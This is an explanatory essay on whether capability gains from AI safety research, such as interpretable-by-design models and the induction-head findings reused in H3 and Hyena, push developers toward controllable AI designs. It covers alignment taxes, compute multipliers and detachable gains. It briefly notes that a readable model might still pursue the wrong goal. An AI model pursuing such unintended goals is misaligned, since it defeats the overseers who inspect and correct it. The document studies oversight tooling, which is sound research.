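# Capability gains from AI safety research and the shift toward more controllable designs

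## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some of it also makes those systems better at their work, and people in the field disagree about whether to welcome that side effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case. The team, at the company Guide Labs, trained a language model called Steerling-8B so that people could trace its output to recognisable concepts inside it. The model's average benchmark score came within about 10% of the scores of ordinary models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

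Capability gains from safety research might shift developers toward more controllable designs. If an interpretable model performs nearly as well as an uninterpretable one, developers have less reason to build the uninterpretable kind. But they might also keep building uninterpretable models as before, in which case the research would only have added another capable model and another set of training techniques.

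### Moonshots, spillovers and two kinds of design

A safety moonshot is an ambitious safety research project with a low chance of full success and a large payoff if it succeeds. One example would be an attempt to build a highly capable AI together with a mathematical proof that it will never take certain actions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has a category for such work called "safety by design" and gives formal proofs about a system's behaviour as its example.

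Most moonshots will miss, more or less by definition. A project that misses can still leave something behind, such as a faster way to search for proofs or a training method that raises test scores. A capability spillover is an improvement of that sort: a gain in what AI systems can do that arises as a side effect of safety research. (Successful projects can produce spillovers too.)

Much then depends on whether the gain goes to an opaque design or a controllable one. An opaque design produces AI systems whose internal workings people cannot reliably read or check. The main example is the standard large transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A controllable design lets people inspect, predict, constrain or correct the system better than they can with current large neural networks. This definition is comparative and fairly easy to meet, so a design can qualify even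 if a great deal about the system remains unexplained.

### Verifiable, modular and interpretable designs

A design is verifiable if a small trusted program can check its outputs or behaviour against a formal specification, which states requirements precisely enough for a machine to apply them. Similarly, a person can check a stranger's finished sudoku in a minute by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once, without trusting the stranger or knowing how they solved it.

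A modular design has parts with limited tasks and connections that people can inspect, like a hi-fi with a separate turntable, amplifier and speakers. If the hi-fi hums, a listener can unplug the turntable to find out whether the hum comes from there.

A model is interpretable by design if its developers train it from the start so that its internal parts correspond to things people can understand. An itemised restaurant bill is similar. Diners can see from the items, but not from the total alone, that the wine made up a third of the bill and that they would have paid exactly that much less without it. The comparison is fairly close because Steerling-8B's score for each candidate word is a sum of contributions from separate concepts plus a remainder.

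Madsen and colleagues give a stricter definition of an inherently interpretable model, with five conditions:

- The parts that people read must take part in the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when somebody alters one of those parts.
- Such alterations must stay within the range of situations that the training covered.
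- The human-readable labels must describe the parts accurately.
- The labelled parts must account for at least a stated share of each prediction.

The labels can mislead a reader even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, a part labeled "sports" may also carry information about gender, which the label leaves out. Madsen and colleagues also limit the claim to specified questions about a model's output. They do not maintain that people can understand the whole network.

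A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. A large neural network that writes mathematical proofs may be entirely opaque, but a proof checker can still tell which of its proofs are valid. A chain of opaque chatbots, with one each to search, draft and review, is modular, and people can read every message passed along it, but they still can't tell why the drafting model wrote what it did. Researchers might find that the concept "cardiology" drove an interpretable model's answer about chest pain, but nobody has a formal specification of good medical advice for a program to check the answer against.

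Researchers may also be able to read a system without being able to correct it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports experiments on Steerling-8B and on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model from Alibaba. With Steerling-8B, the experimenters could overwrite the strength of individual concepts while the model ran. The paper concludes that methods acting on a model's internals could not correct its errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect. This is one paper on two small models, but it is a reason not to treat "interpretable" and "controllable" as synonyms.

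### How a large language model is trained, and why the result is hard to inspect

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The measure of error, or loss, is

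$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

where $x^i$ is the token at position $i$, $x^{<i}$ is everything before it, $N$ is the length of the text and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a penalty of 0.69 at that position. A model that gave it one chance in a hundred incurs 4.61. The procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. (Steerling-8B, which is small by current standards, went through 1.2 trillion tokens in pretraining, on a variant of the task in which the model fills in blanked-out tokens.)

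A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning, usually after training it to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a second model that imitates human raters' preferences, or from an automatic test, such as whether code runs correctly. Reinforcement learning from human ratings is itself a possible example of a capability spillover, because researchers developed it largely to make AI do what people intend, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

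Both stages grade the output only. The loss falls when predictions improve, whatever arrangement of weights brought the improvement about, so there is no pressure on the network to organise itself into parts that each mean one thing. Madsen and colleagues trace the difficulty of inspection to this point. In their view, tools that researchers apply after training look for a structure that training never created. They go through several of these tools:

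- A probe is a small classifier that tries to detect some piece of information in the model's internal activity. Success shows that the information is present. The model may still make no use of it.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the internal activity into a long list of simpler features. In work that Madsen and colleagues cite, autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point produced different lists, and random baselines did as well as fully trained ones on some tests.
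- The reasoning that a model writes out before its answer can be plausible and still differ from the computation that produced the answer.

Guide Labs builds the alternative, so it has a stake in this diagnosis. But the individual findings mostly come from other groups, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are useful and have revealed striking features. "Hard to inspect" is therefore a fair summary, though "impossible to inspect" would go too far.

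### Differential technological development

The idea of favouring some technologies over others for safety is older than large language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, stopping its development is probably impossible. For something like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of a ban could be fatal to humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", or "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots before the nanobots. He considered developments that help offence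 and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a country that one considers responsible makes them.

That paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, because Bostrom expected it to help with the other dangers. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would classify it that way. Well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield can defend its owner, for example, but the owner may also feel freer to strike first. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, since a ban can be imperfect and still useful, like a lock that won't stop a determined burglar. The classification problem also applies to AI models. One person can see a readable, high-performing model as a safer replacement, while another sees the same model as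 one more powerful system.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) restated the idea for a policy audience, using low-emission technologies as its model of how timing can reduce harm. The paper distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies, which reduce the risk without modifying it, and substitutes, which deliver similar benefits with less risk. For a coal plant, these might be a carbon filter on the chimney, a sea wall and a wind farm, respectively. A controllable AI design is a substitute, like the wind farm, so it lowers risk only to the extent that people use it instead of the riskier design it could replace.

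The approach is useful in practice only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one of several ways to find policy options. The peer-reviewed version came out in 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, applies the idea to the choice between AI designs. The consortium would promote safer architectures and restrict the training of black-box models. It would enforce this restriction through export controls on chips. According to the proposal, safer designs carry a "safety tax" and substantial evidence for them is still missing. The case for welcoming capability spillovers includes no such enforcement, so it depends on controllable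 designs being good enough to attract users.

### The five premises

Spelled out, that case needs five things to be true.

1. **The gain belongs to the controllable design.** Whoever wants the improvement has to adopt the design along with it. If engineers can lift the improvement out and put it into an ordinary transformer, it is a detachable gain, and opaque systems benefit too.
2. **The gain makes that design competitive.** It need not win on every test. It has to come close enough in performance and price that a developer with a product to ship would seriously consider it, which means that the alignment tax, the extra cost of building the safer version, must become small or disappear.
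3. **Developers then use it in place of opaque systems.** Suppose a hospital buys an interpretable model to sort incoming patients and keeps an opaque chatbot for everything else. The purchase has displaced opaque AI only if the hospital would otherwise have given the sorting to an opaque system.
4. **The design stays controllable as it grows more capable.** A model that people can read at 8 billion weights might not stay readable at a hundred times the size. Failure here could be worse than no progress, because developers might put a powerful system to work on the strength of safety properties that it had only when it was smaller.
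5. **The benefit exceeds the harm of faster progress overall.** Even a complete switch to controllable designs could bring very powerful AI sooner and leave less time to prepare for it.

The first three form a chain, because a gain that also improves opaque systems does little for the controllable design's relative position, and an uncompetitive design won't replace much. The fourth determines how long the benefit lasts. The fifth is a comparison of sizes, so it can fail even when the other four hold.

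The rival view is that the gain simply adds to total capability. People who hold this view deny premise 1, premise 3 or both. They therefore also deny premise 5, because without displacement there is no benefit to weigh against the faster progress. On this view, if capability in general is the source of the danger, such a gain would be worse than what Bostrom calls a neutral development.

*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, an online essay on interpretability research, helps show where premise 1 is weakest. It distinguishes improvements within the current way of building AI from the discovery of a new way. If a tool for looking inside models helps engineers tune an existing architecture, opaque systems benefit directly. If the same tool leads to a new architecture, the gain might stay with the new design, though that design need not be controllable. The essay also describes a scenario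 in which an interpretability team publishes a result that happens to improve performance, and the rest of the field, which had treated interpretability as a curiosity, rushes to look for more such gains. It cautions that the effect is hard to measure, since the same researchers might have made as much progress by other means.

A reader's comment under the essay describes a slower route to the same end. People see AI becoming more promising and invest more in companies and products, which strengthens competition and leads the competitors to seek still more capability. Premise 2, if true, would not prevent this and may make it worse, since a competitive controllable design is one more reason to invest. The rival view is also consistent with premise 4, because a design could remain readable at any size and attract many users while the opaque systems kept all of theirs.

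## The alignment tax and what it means to lower it

Whether a controllable design can compete depends largely on its alignment tax. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the term, by markovial and Dakara, defines it as the additional cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned (reliably does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be money, developer time, extra computing power or worse performance. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so developers can have only an unaligned system or none. markovial and Dakara expect real cases to fall in between.

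The definition does not specify which unaligned system to compare against, and the choice can change whether the tax is positive or negative. A chatbot trained to be both helpful and harmless is far more useful than the raw pretrained model, so the tax is negative relative to that model. But the chatbot probably does slightly worse on some requests than one that had the same helpfulness training and never learned to refuse anything, which would make the tax positive. Much of the disagreement about negative taxes comes from using different comparisons.

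A controllable design with a low alignment tax makes a system easier to check and correct, but does not by itself make the system aligned. People might read a model's internal concepts perfectly well and find that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

The wiki entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses to the tax. The first is to be willing to pay it, with companies and governments accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry adds that this could mean persuading individual developers to pay, or helping a group of them coordinate so that they all do. The second is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. In the coal plant example, these correspond respectively to building a better wind farm and fitting a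 cheaper filter to the chimney.

Lowering the alignment tax changes what a developer builds only if the tax falls to a level the developer will accept. If a developer will accept a 10% tax, research that cuts it from 60% to 30% is good progress but doesn't change the developer's choice.

### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax by where the cost falls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

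- A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payments to human raters. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense does not depend on the model's size.
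- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months. With existing code and data to reuse, Leike thought three months would produce a pretty good model, but he expected that more capable models would eventually need new methods.

Leike also proposed a way to measure the performance tax. If an aligned model needs T% more compute while running to match the baseline on a task, the tax on that task is T%. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but a reader pointed out that the figure should be 30%, since the model would have to write one answer to each of those tasks anyway.

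Techniques applied while a model runs differ widely in their alignment tax. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares its method with generating eight full answers and keeping the best, which is a 700% tax. The method matches that result by intervening on only about a fifth of the tokens, and it uses roughly twice the ordinary computation, a tax of about 100%. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) transfers safe behaviour between models by mixing their scores for the next token. This made four models between 4.9 and 6.6 times slower. A budget setting reduced the slowdown to about 2 times and kept about 80% of the safety benefit.

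The performance tax also varies by task, so a single average can hide large differences. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small models before and after an alignment procedure. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.4 to 61.1 on a test of truthfulness but fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on a test of school mathematics. That drop would matter to a company selling a maths tutor, while a company selling a fact-checker might never notice it. The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, which fits the other model, Llama3.1-8B, much better. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found a similar spread in one model with 4 billion weights, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Performance held up on one task, fell a little on another and fell severely on a third.

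The alignment tax a developer can bear depends on the market. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, since customers can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he notes the products differed in other ways too. AI systems that do alignment research don't have to win customers, so they could bear much higher taxes. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. Leike thinks even a tenfold or hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for these systems.

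### Negative taxes and windfalls

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024), AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued that the alignment tax should ideally be negative, meaning that making a system safer also makes it more capable. AE Studio considers any plan unrealistic if it ignores the strong commercial incentive to build more capable systems. A safety technique with no tax gives developers no reason to avoid it, but also no reason to seek it out. If the safety property itself makes the system more capable, then developers who care only about capability will adopt it. In the best case AE Studio can imagine, a technique would eliminate the risk of extinction and also improve AI so much that nobody could compete without it.

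AE Studio calls the idea speculative and says that robust techniques of this kind don't yet exist. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which every leading company has adopted. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights. OpenAI's o1 is a weaker example. AE Studio credits its safety and reasoning gains to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but a commenter noted that OpenAI did not say in its public documentation whether it had trained o1 that way.

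James Brady of Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, looks at a company's finances instead of a model's scores. He calls an investment an "alignment windfall" if the company expects it to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) and it also improves the company's bottom line, on net, over the next 3 to 12 months. If it hurts the bottom line over that period, he calls it an alignment tax. His leading example of a windfall is Elicit's own product, which splits research tasks into steps that people can check, so he has a stake in the idea.

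Brady argues that companies pursue the windfalls they know about. Startups plan a month or two ahead and keep their discoveries secret, so many windfalls may go unnoticed. People outside the companies can find and publicise them, or change which approaches are profitable. A regulator can make an unsafe approach more expensive, and public concern about safety can make a safe product sell better, as it did for Volvo.

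Because the window is short, a technique that loses money for eighteen months and then earns it back many times over would count as a tax. Brady's definition is therefore more useful for predicting what an impatient company will do and less useful for judging whether the technique is cheap in the long run.

### Objections to the negative tax

A commenter on AE Studio's post objected that a technique can take almost no effort to create and still use resources every time it runs. For example, an AI agent might think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Its developers can use the same code to check whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it will hurt anyone. Adding the last check takes hardly any engineering, but it makes the agent a little slower. The check therefore has a small positive alignment tax, even though thinking through consequences makes the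 agent more capable.

AE Studio accepted that assigning a negative tax to a whole technique may be too simple. It then distinguished techniques that developers can direct at either safety or capability from those in which the capability gain is integral to how the safety technique works, and placed human feedback in the second group. The commenter had already addressed that example in the original objection, arguing that the model would probably become even more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. AE Studio is comparing the trained model with the raw one, while the commenter is comparing it with the best model that the same training could produce. The commenter's baseline seems more relevant to a developer deciding what to ship, since raw models are hardly competitive as chatbots.

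Another reader asked what else the money could buy. If a company could gain more capability by spending its alignment budget elsewhere, the alignment work has a positive tax even when it improves the model. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. That is possible, but an improvement in the model isn't enough to show it.

Windfalls fare better on both points, because running costs already show up in a company's bottom line, and a company that knows of a more profitable investment can compare the two. They have more trouble with an objection that separates three quantities which people call the alignment tax:

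- The nearest gap is the difference in difficulty between the safe transformative AI that is closest to current technology and the dangerous one that is closest.
- The expected gap is how much harder we should expect transformative AI to be if it turns out safe, compared with transformative AI of whatever kind.
- The average drag is how much safety work takes away from the usefulness of AI in general.

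The drag can be negative while both gaps remain positive. Suppose, with invented figures, that four routes to transformative AI are equally likely. Three lead to dangerous systems and cost $10 billion, $12 billion and $14 billion. The fourth leads to a safe system and costs $20 billion. The nearest gap is $10 billion. The average cost of the four routes is $14 billion, so the expected gap is $6 billion. If a safety team then discovers a training method that makes AI more useful and cuts the cost of building it by $2 billion, the drag is negative. The effect on the gaps depends on who can use the method.

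| | Before | Every route gets cheaper | Only the safe route gets cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest dangerous AI | $10bn | $8bn | $10bn |
| Cheapest safe AI | $20bn | $18bn | $18bn |
| Nearest gap | $10bn | $10bn | $8bn |
| Expected gap | $6bn | $6bn | $4.5bn |

If every route gets cheaper, both gaps stay the same and dangerous AI takes $2 billion less to reach. The commenter concluded that it was "way too hasty" to call a negative drag optimistic.

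AE Studio agreed that a negative drag doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It said it was celebrating only techniques that inherently improve both alignment and capabilities, so that whoever wants the most capable AI has to adopt the safe approach. This claim belongs in the last column of the table, where only the safe route benefits. The position is coherent but much narrower than the post's title suggests. Even in that column, the dangerous route is still far cheaper, and a developer who looked only at cost would not switch unless the gain exceeded $10 billion.

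A windfall can belong to either category. Brady's definition requires the company to expect a benefit for alignment and to earn money, and a company could meet both conditions even if its least careful competitor copied the method a month later.

### Measuring the tax as a compute multiplier

Leike's percentage prices the cost of running a model. Researchers can price training in a similar way, by asking how much more compute one design needs to reach the same loss as another. For a controllable design and an opaque one, the multiplier at loss $L$ is

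$$m(L) = \frac{C_{\text{controllable}}(L)}{C_{\text{opaque}}(L)}$$

where $C$ is the compute that each design needs to reach that loss. A multiplier of 1 means no tax, 2 means a tax of 100%, and anything below 1 is a negative tax. Studies of AI progress often use the inverse, called the compute-equivalent gain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2.

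The comparison has to hold performance equal. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so both performance and compute differ. This result doesn't give a compute multiplier, since closing a 10% gap in score might take very little compute or a great deal.

For many kinds of model, loss falls with compute roughly as a power law, $L = A\,C^{-a}$, if developers choose the best model size for each budget. The coefficient $A$ sets the height of the curve and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it falls. Rearranging gives $C = (A/L)^{1/a}$. If both designs have the same exponent, the loss cancels out of the ratio:

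$$m = \left(\frac{A_{\text{controllable}}}{A_{\text{opaque}}}\right)^{1/a}$$

The multiplier is therefore the same at every scale, and it can be large. With an exponent of 0.05, a coefficient only 5% higher gives a compute multiplier of $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65.

Now suppose that the exponents differ slightly, at 0.050 for the opaque design and 0.048 for the controllable one, and that the curves meet at $C = 1$. (The unit is arbitrary. It might be one small laboratory experiment.) Setting the losses equal gives

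$$m = C_{\text{opaque}}^{\,0.050/0.048 \,-\, 1} = C_{\text{opaque}}^{\,1/24}$$

The multiplier is about 1.33 when the opaque design uses 1,000 units of compute and about 1.78 when it uses 1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in scale raises the multiplier by about 10%, so it grows without limit.

Real comparisons show both patterns, though they don't involve controllable designs. Diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right, are close to the constant case. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) found that they needed 16 times as much compute as ordinary models and improved with scale at a similar rate. To check that figure, Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). They trained models of 7 to 10 sizes at each of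 five compute budgets, took the lowest loss each budget could reach, and fitted a curve through those points for each design.

Wang and colleagues got a multiplier of 17.8 with the older scoring method, which assumes that the model fills in blanks in random order. In use, the model first fills in the blanks it is most confident about, and scoring the same models in that order cut the multiplier to 12.8. Filling in text in blocks of 32 tokens, with an architecture that needs less compute, lowered it to 7.8, and blocks of 4 lowered it to 3.0. Much of the original "tax" therefore came from the scoring method and from engineering that nobody had done yet. The exponents were 0.0618 for ordinary models and between 0.0623 and 0.0659 for the diffusion models, so the gap changes only slowly with scale.

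This matters for Steerling-8B, which also learned by filling in blanks. Any comparison with ordinary models mixes the overhead of that training method with the overhead of interpretability. Training compute also isn't the only consideration, since a design that takes more compute to train can be faster to run. Wang and colleagues cite diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary ones at comparable accuracy.

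The best example of a growing multiplier is the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, they found scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at 2017 compute levels.

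Extrapolations like these are fragile. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the innovations they considered had made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. When they changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking their multipliers from within the range of compute they tested.

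### Why the shape of the curve matters for adoption

A constant compute multiplier amounts to a fixed delay. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer whose design needs twice the compute reaches each level of loss about six months after an equally funded competitor. Customers who value a readable model might accept that delay, or a government could cover the extra cost with a subsidy set at a fixed percentage. The dollar cost would still grow as training runs get larger.

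A safety method that multiplies compute by a constant factor can still require far too much of it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that its readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. For training alone, that amounts to a lag of roughly three to five years behind ordinary models.

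If the multiplier keeps growing with compute, the tax eventually exceeds any fixed limit a developer sets. In the worked example, a developer who will accept a tax of up to 50% uses the controllable design until its opaque competitors reach about 17,000 units of compute, and then abandons it. Developers may therefore use the design in small models but not in the largest ones, which people most need to inspect and correct. Small experiments would not reveal this problem, because the tax is lowest at that scale.

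The multiplier can also shrink. If the exponents in the example were swapped and the controllable design started out needing twice the compute, it would need the same compute as the opaque design at about 34 million units and less beyond that. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Such a controllable design would look like a poor choice in every small-scale test, so someone would have to pay for a large training run before knowing whether it was worthwhile.

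## Whether a capability gain can be separated from the safe design that produced it

A controllable design can become cheaper and better and still win no users, because competitors may copy whatever improved it. Premise 1 assumes they can't. The test is whether a developer who does not care about safety at all could take the gain and leave the safety property behind. If so, the gain is detachable.

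### Testing for a detachable gain

Researchers can test this by training three models with equal compute: the controllable design, an ordinary opaque model, and a stripped version that keeps everything from the controllable design except the safety property. Suppose, with invented scores, that the opaque model gets 60, the controllable one 70 and the stripped one 68. Eight of the ten points gained would then be separable from the safety property. If the stripped version got only 60, the whole gain would depend on the safety property, as premise 1 requires. If it got 72, something else in the design would have produced the gain, and the safety property would have lowered the score by two points.

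The compute that Guide Labs saved with Steerling-8B supports premise 1 only if the saving comes from the concepts that make the model readable. If it comes from well-chosen training data, an opaque model could use the same data.

A gain that passes the test can still be separated from the safe design later. Developers can use distillation, which trains an opaque model to imitate the answers of a controllable one, to copy some of the ability without the design. Parts of a safe design can also be useful on their own. For example, a proof checker can supply the training signal for an opaque model.

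Some gains cannot be separated from the safe design because they are the safety property itself. A hospital that wants to trace each recommendation to the concepts behind it can't do so with an opaque model, however capable the model is. But this kind of gain attracts only customers who want it, and it won't show up in a benchmark score.

### What induction heads are

A study of how transformers use earlier text led to one of the clearest cases of a capability gain being separated from the work that produced it. Transformers use earlier text through an operation called attention. At each position, attention compares the current token with every token before it and passes on an average of the information stored at those earlier tokens, weighted by how well each one matches. Each layer of a transformer has many copies of this operation, called attention heads.

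Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story mentions a Mrs Quillfeather, whose name the software splits into "Quill" and "feather". When "Quill" comes up a second time, two heads in different layers work together to predict the rest:

1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information from each token to the one after it. The position of the first "feather" therefore holds a record that "Quill" came just before.
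2. The induction head, in a later layer, looks for positions with a record of "Quill". It finds "feather" and raises the probability that "feather" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the model isn't relying on a memorised list of common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They analysed 34 transformers during training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, in the same short period that in-context learning improved sharply. Changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other, and disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers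 called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

Later work supports the finding for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance on an artificial prediction task when the experimenters disabled their induction heads. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

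Olsson and colleagues undertook the original study because they hoped that reverse-engineering transformers would help with present and future safety problems. In-context learning interested them partly because it makes a model's behaviour harder to predict after a long text.

### How H3 and Hyena used the finding

Attention compares every token in a text with every earlier one. This takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons for $n$ tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the work. By 2022 researchers had several alternatives that needed less computation on long texts, but they were worse at modeling language.

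Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used induction heads to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special symbol appears partway through a sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a single "a", and must answer "2". They cite Olsson and colleagues' claim that the ability to do such tasks explains most in-context learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models with two layers.

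| Type of layer | Induction head task | Associative recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Gated State Spaces and S4D are state space models. Instead of keeping every earlier token, a state space model keeps a running summary, or state, and updates it at each step:

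$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the state, $y_i$ is the output, and training sets the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly, from an empty starting state, gives

$$y_i = CB\,u_i + CAB\,u_{i-1} + CA^2B\,u_{i-2} + \dots$$

Each output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights depend only on how far back an input lies. This sum is a convolution, so the fast Fourier transform can compute all $n$ outputs in a number of steps proportional to $n\log n$. But the fixed weights also explain the poor scores, since how well the model retains a token can't depend on what the token is.

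Fu and colleagues designed the H3 layer to add what was missing. It makes three signals from the input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them as

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two signals position by position. In the associative recall example, the shift component holds the last few tokens, so it still has "a" when the model reads "2". The inner multiplication lets "2" through because "a" came just before it. The diagonal component then stores "2" for the rest of the sequence, and when "a" appears again, the multiplication by $Q$ releases it. All of this still takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps.

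The improvement carried over to real text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. With about 125 million weights, H3 reached 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues built on H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They cited mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks, as the basis for their test tasks. They made the tasks harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, and designed a layer that alternates long convolutions with multiplications. With 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less compute.

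The theoretical saving is much larger than the real one. For 65,536 tokens, $n^2$ is about 4.3 billion and $n\log_2 n$ is about 1 million, a ratio of roughly 4,000. Compared with highly optimised attention, Poli and colleagues measured a speed-up of 100 times at about that length and only 2 times at 8,000 tokens. The real saving is smaller partly because today's chips and software suit attention very well.

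The speed-up did not bring interpretability with it. Fu and colleagues took a description of something attention can do from the interpretability research and turned it into a test. A layer can pass this test whether or not people can interpret it. H3 models also train on the usual loss, which doesn't reward interpretable parts. Fu and colleagues could write weights by hand that make an H3 layer solve associative recall, but training a language model need not produce those weights. A developer indifferent to safety could therefore take the whole gain. Doing so wouldn't even mean giving up a controllable design, since the original study explained transformers and did not build an alternative to them.

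The new layers may also have made inspection harder. An attention head's weights show which earlier tokens it drew on, while a state space model compresses all the earlier tokens into one state. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) had to work out again, for hybrid models, how facts are looked up. They gave twelve models, both transformers and hybrids, two-step prompts, such as locating a ball that belongs to Alice when Alice is in the garden. They then copied internal states from one prompt into another to see which answer the model would give.

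In every model, an attention layer turned the intermediate name into the answer, much as earlier research on transformers would suggest. But in some hybrids, layers after the last attention layer also retrieved facts from their own memory. Writing a different fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither a hybrid's architecture nor its training determined whether it did this, so knowledge about transformers applied only partly to hybrids.

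### Whether the gain reached leading models

H3 became an example in arguments about whether interpretability research is dangerous. In 2023, some alignment researchers judged that no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that none seemed to hold up in larger models. They noted that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks help less as the networks grow. Their view was reasonable at the time, since the largest H3 model had 2.7 billion weights and the Hyena language models had fewer than a billion.

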